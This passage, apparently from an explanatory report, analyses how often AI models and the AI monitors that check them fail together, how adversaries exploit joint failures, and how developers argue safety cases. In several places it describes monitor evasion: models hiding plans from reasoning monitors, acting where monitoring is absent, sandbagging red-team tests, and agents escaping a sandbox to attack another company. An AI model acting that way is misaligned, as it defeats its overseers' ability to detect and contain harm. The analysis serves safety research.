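They then ask which techniques would be likely to fail under each of seven conditions. The table rearranges their results.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the technique's cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
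| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
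| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share the most failure conditions. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three, so any one of those five could cause total failure for a developer who relied on these techniques. They are also the easiest to add to current training methods. Only the last condition threatens both debate and representation engineering, which makes them a promising pair. However, Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

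The comparison rests on reasoned judgement rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call it "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries in the table conflict with their own discussion. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as unaffected by faked good behaviour and collusion, but they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting shared conditions also gives each one equal weight, although one likely condition could matter more than several improbable ones. Two techniques that are weak under the same condition also won't necessarily fail on the same occasion.

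Dung and Mai limit the comparison to methods that shape the model itself. They leave out monitoring but consider it a promising addition because it works so differently from those methods.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Many monitors are AI models, so their value depends partly on whether they miss the same things as the models they check. Programs written by AI models have often shared faults, and models' answers to ordinary questions also contain shared errors.

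In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

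| Leaderboard | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed the random figure. The measure also doesn't show how often both models are wrong, so an analyst can't use it as the correlation ρ in the earlier formulas. It is most relevant to a check that compares two models' answers, because such a check can't reveal a mistake they both make.

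More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. In the regression Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same answer on 60 per cent of the questions both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

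Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the real ones. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with ten options would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 0.1 per cent. If the real models agree on 90 per cent, κ is (0.900 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811), or 0.47. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its top choice.

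Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy but only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why more accurate models were more similar.

Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. After controlling for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 per cent. These results are correlations, and nobody has yet shown that making a model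 less similar to the models it judges would make it a better judge.

### Newer models and larger panels

Later studies have found similar overlap when many models vote or judge together. If the errors of n judges have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the panel gives about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between judges (ρ) was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the errors on those items were reports of a contradiction that did not exist, which suggests a shared bias rather than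 chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a ten-judge panel is equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, or 2.9 on a set of safety questions.

Voting among models can even be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

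The correlations between pairs don't determine how often all members of a group fail together, as the earlier three-channel example showed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) demonstrates this with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair predicts that all would fail on 2.3 per cent of the problems, and a copula with stronger tail dependence predicts 2.6 per cent.

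Chen attributes the gap to a cause that makes all the models fail together, like a lethal shock in the binomial failure rate model. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, since the grader would mark every correct model wrong. There were only 17 joint failures, so a few problems with wrong keys would noticeably change the joint failure rate. The 95 per cent range for that rate is 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

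In a smaller group of 15 models that Chen tested, using models from different companies reduced the dependence only slightly. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

How much models' errors overlap depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, with Claude and Gemini at 0.74. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This runs against the trend for more accurate models to have more correlated errors,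 but with 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be as high as about 0.36. A developer who wants to rely on two models being independent therefore has to measure their independence on the task they will perform.

Checks that work in different ways may be less likely to miss the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two model-based checks both missed far more cases than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, while the result for a rule-based check and a model-based check was close to the prediction.

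### An adversary who looks for joint failures

None of these tests used an adversary who was trying to make several safeguards fail together. A person trying to misuse a model would look for cases where that happens, and so might a model trying to escape its overseers' control. Critics can therefore object that correlations measured on ordinary cases don't put any upper bound on the risk.

The earlier model of changing conditions shows why this objection is serious. That model averaged the joint failure probability over all the conditions a system meets, but an adversary can choose the condition, so the relevant figure is the maximum. In the example where severe conditions made up 1 per cent of demands, two channels failed together with probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. If an adversary could cause severe conditions every time, the probability would be 0.1², or 0.01, which is 100 times higher.

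An adversary can also learn from failed attempts. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 300 tries. Similarly, three independent layers that each stop 99 per cent of random attempts let only one in a million through, but an attacker who can work on one layer at a time may succeed far more often.

Yang accepts this limit, saying that the results bound nothing about an attacker who targets the joint failures.

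Measurements of how often two checks fail together in ordinary use are still useful. An attacker who could produce the same cases could choose the ones most likely to defeat both checks, so the ordinary joint failure rate is a minimum for the rate under attack. These measurements can't establish that the checks are independent under attack, but they can refute that claim. If the checks often fail together when nobody is trying to defeat them, a developer has good reason to reject the pair.

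The maximum also gives developers a reason to use different kinds of safeguard. In the earlier example, one channel was more likely to fail in storms and the other in heatwaves. An adversary who could cause a storm or a heatwave, but not both at once, would make both channels fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.0001, or 10⁻⁵. That is a thousandth of the probability for two channels with the same weakness.

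The best reply to the objection is to test the layers together under attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous tests in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that the system should keep separate. Testers can then look for joint failures directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

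Detection also helps, because it limits how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of defeating every layer, and each failed attempt has a 1-in-100 chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker then has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to about 63 per cent, so the developer also has to make new accounts hard to get.

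This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If testers try 30,000 attacks and none succeeds, the 3/p rule doesn't give a limit on the failure probability, because the attempts aren't a random sample of what a future attacker will try. If the tester is an AI model that fakes good behaviour, it might also hold back when its developers ask it to attack their containment. The failure of alignment training would then undermine the evidence for containment too.

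### What developers claim about their layers

A developer would have to deal with these problems in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with high safety requirements have long used safety cases.

In its 2024 sketches of AI safety cases, Anthropic says a safety case should ideally conclude with "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". A developer who relies on several layers can't calculate a useful bound without estimating how much the layers' failures depend on each other. Anthropic describes the sketches as outlines of an argument and says a full case would need much more detailed quantitative assessment.

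OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The document is a plan for future safety cases, with initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. It does not provide a finished argument that OpenAI's layers of safeguards fail independently.

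According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to help prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff.

That expectation assumes some independence between the layers. It would hold even if they often failed together, as long as they didn't always. OpenAI gives physical and structural reasons for part of it. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and surrounds them with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. These measures don't rely on the model's good intentions, but they can have flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and the company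 concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind has also appealed to defence in depth, mainly against misuse. Appealing to the principle doesn't establish how much protection each added layer gives.

OpenAI says it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, which is better than approving each layer separately. But testing for rare joint failures takes so many trials that OpenAI must also consider what could cause several layers to fail together.

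Suppose harm requires all three layers to fail. With invented failure probabilities of 1 in 100 for alignment, 1 in 10 for monitoring and 1 in 100 for containment, the product rule gives a probability of harm of 10⁻⁵. But the developer might have measured the monitoring figure on honest mistakes. If the model is deliberately hiding what it does, the monitor might miss 6 cases in 10, and containment might fail 1 time in 5. The probability of harm would then be 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 1.2 × 10⁻³, 120 times higher.

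To argue for independence, a developer could list what the layers share, as with the shuttle.

| Shared item | How it could weaken several layers | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models | The monitor overlooks the same problems as the model it checks | Joint misses on cases that people have labelled |
| Written reasoning | A misaligned model leaves its plan out of the text that the monitor reads | Monitoring tests on models trained to conceal their aims |
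| Past incidents | Training, monitoring and tests all focus on problems that have already happened | Tests on incidents that the designers haven't seen |
| Hacking skill | A model that can escape its sandbox can also interfere with the monitor | Attacks on containment and monitoring together |

During training and before deployment, OpenAI tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which addresses part of the second row.

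The risk in the third row applies to any programme that learns from its failures. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents and rebuilt its safety system around defence in depth and monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It turned the observed failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This is good evidence about similar failures, but if the company also designed its monitors around the same incidents, a new kind of failure could get past both the training and the monitors.

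Monitors also miss problems in activity they don't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning beyond the work it considered riskiest. *Managing frontier AI risk* says the monitoring now covers most deployment settings, including all internal ones where models use tools. If a monitor covers 95 per cent of a model's activity and misses 1 in 100 problems there, it misses about 6 in 100 overall. A model that could tell where monitoring was absent might do most of its harm in those places.

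Even without evidence about the rows of the table, a developer can use the most reliable layer's failure probability as an upper limit on the probability that all the layers fail together. This works only if the developer has measured that layer against the same adversary.
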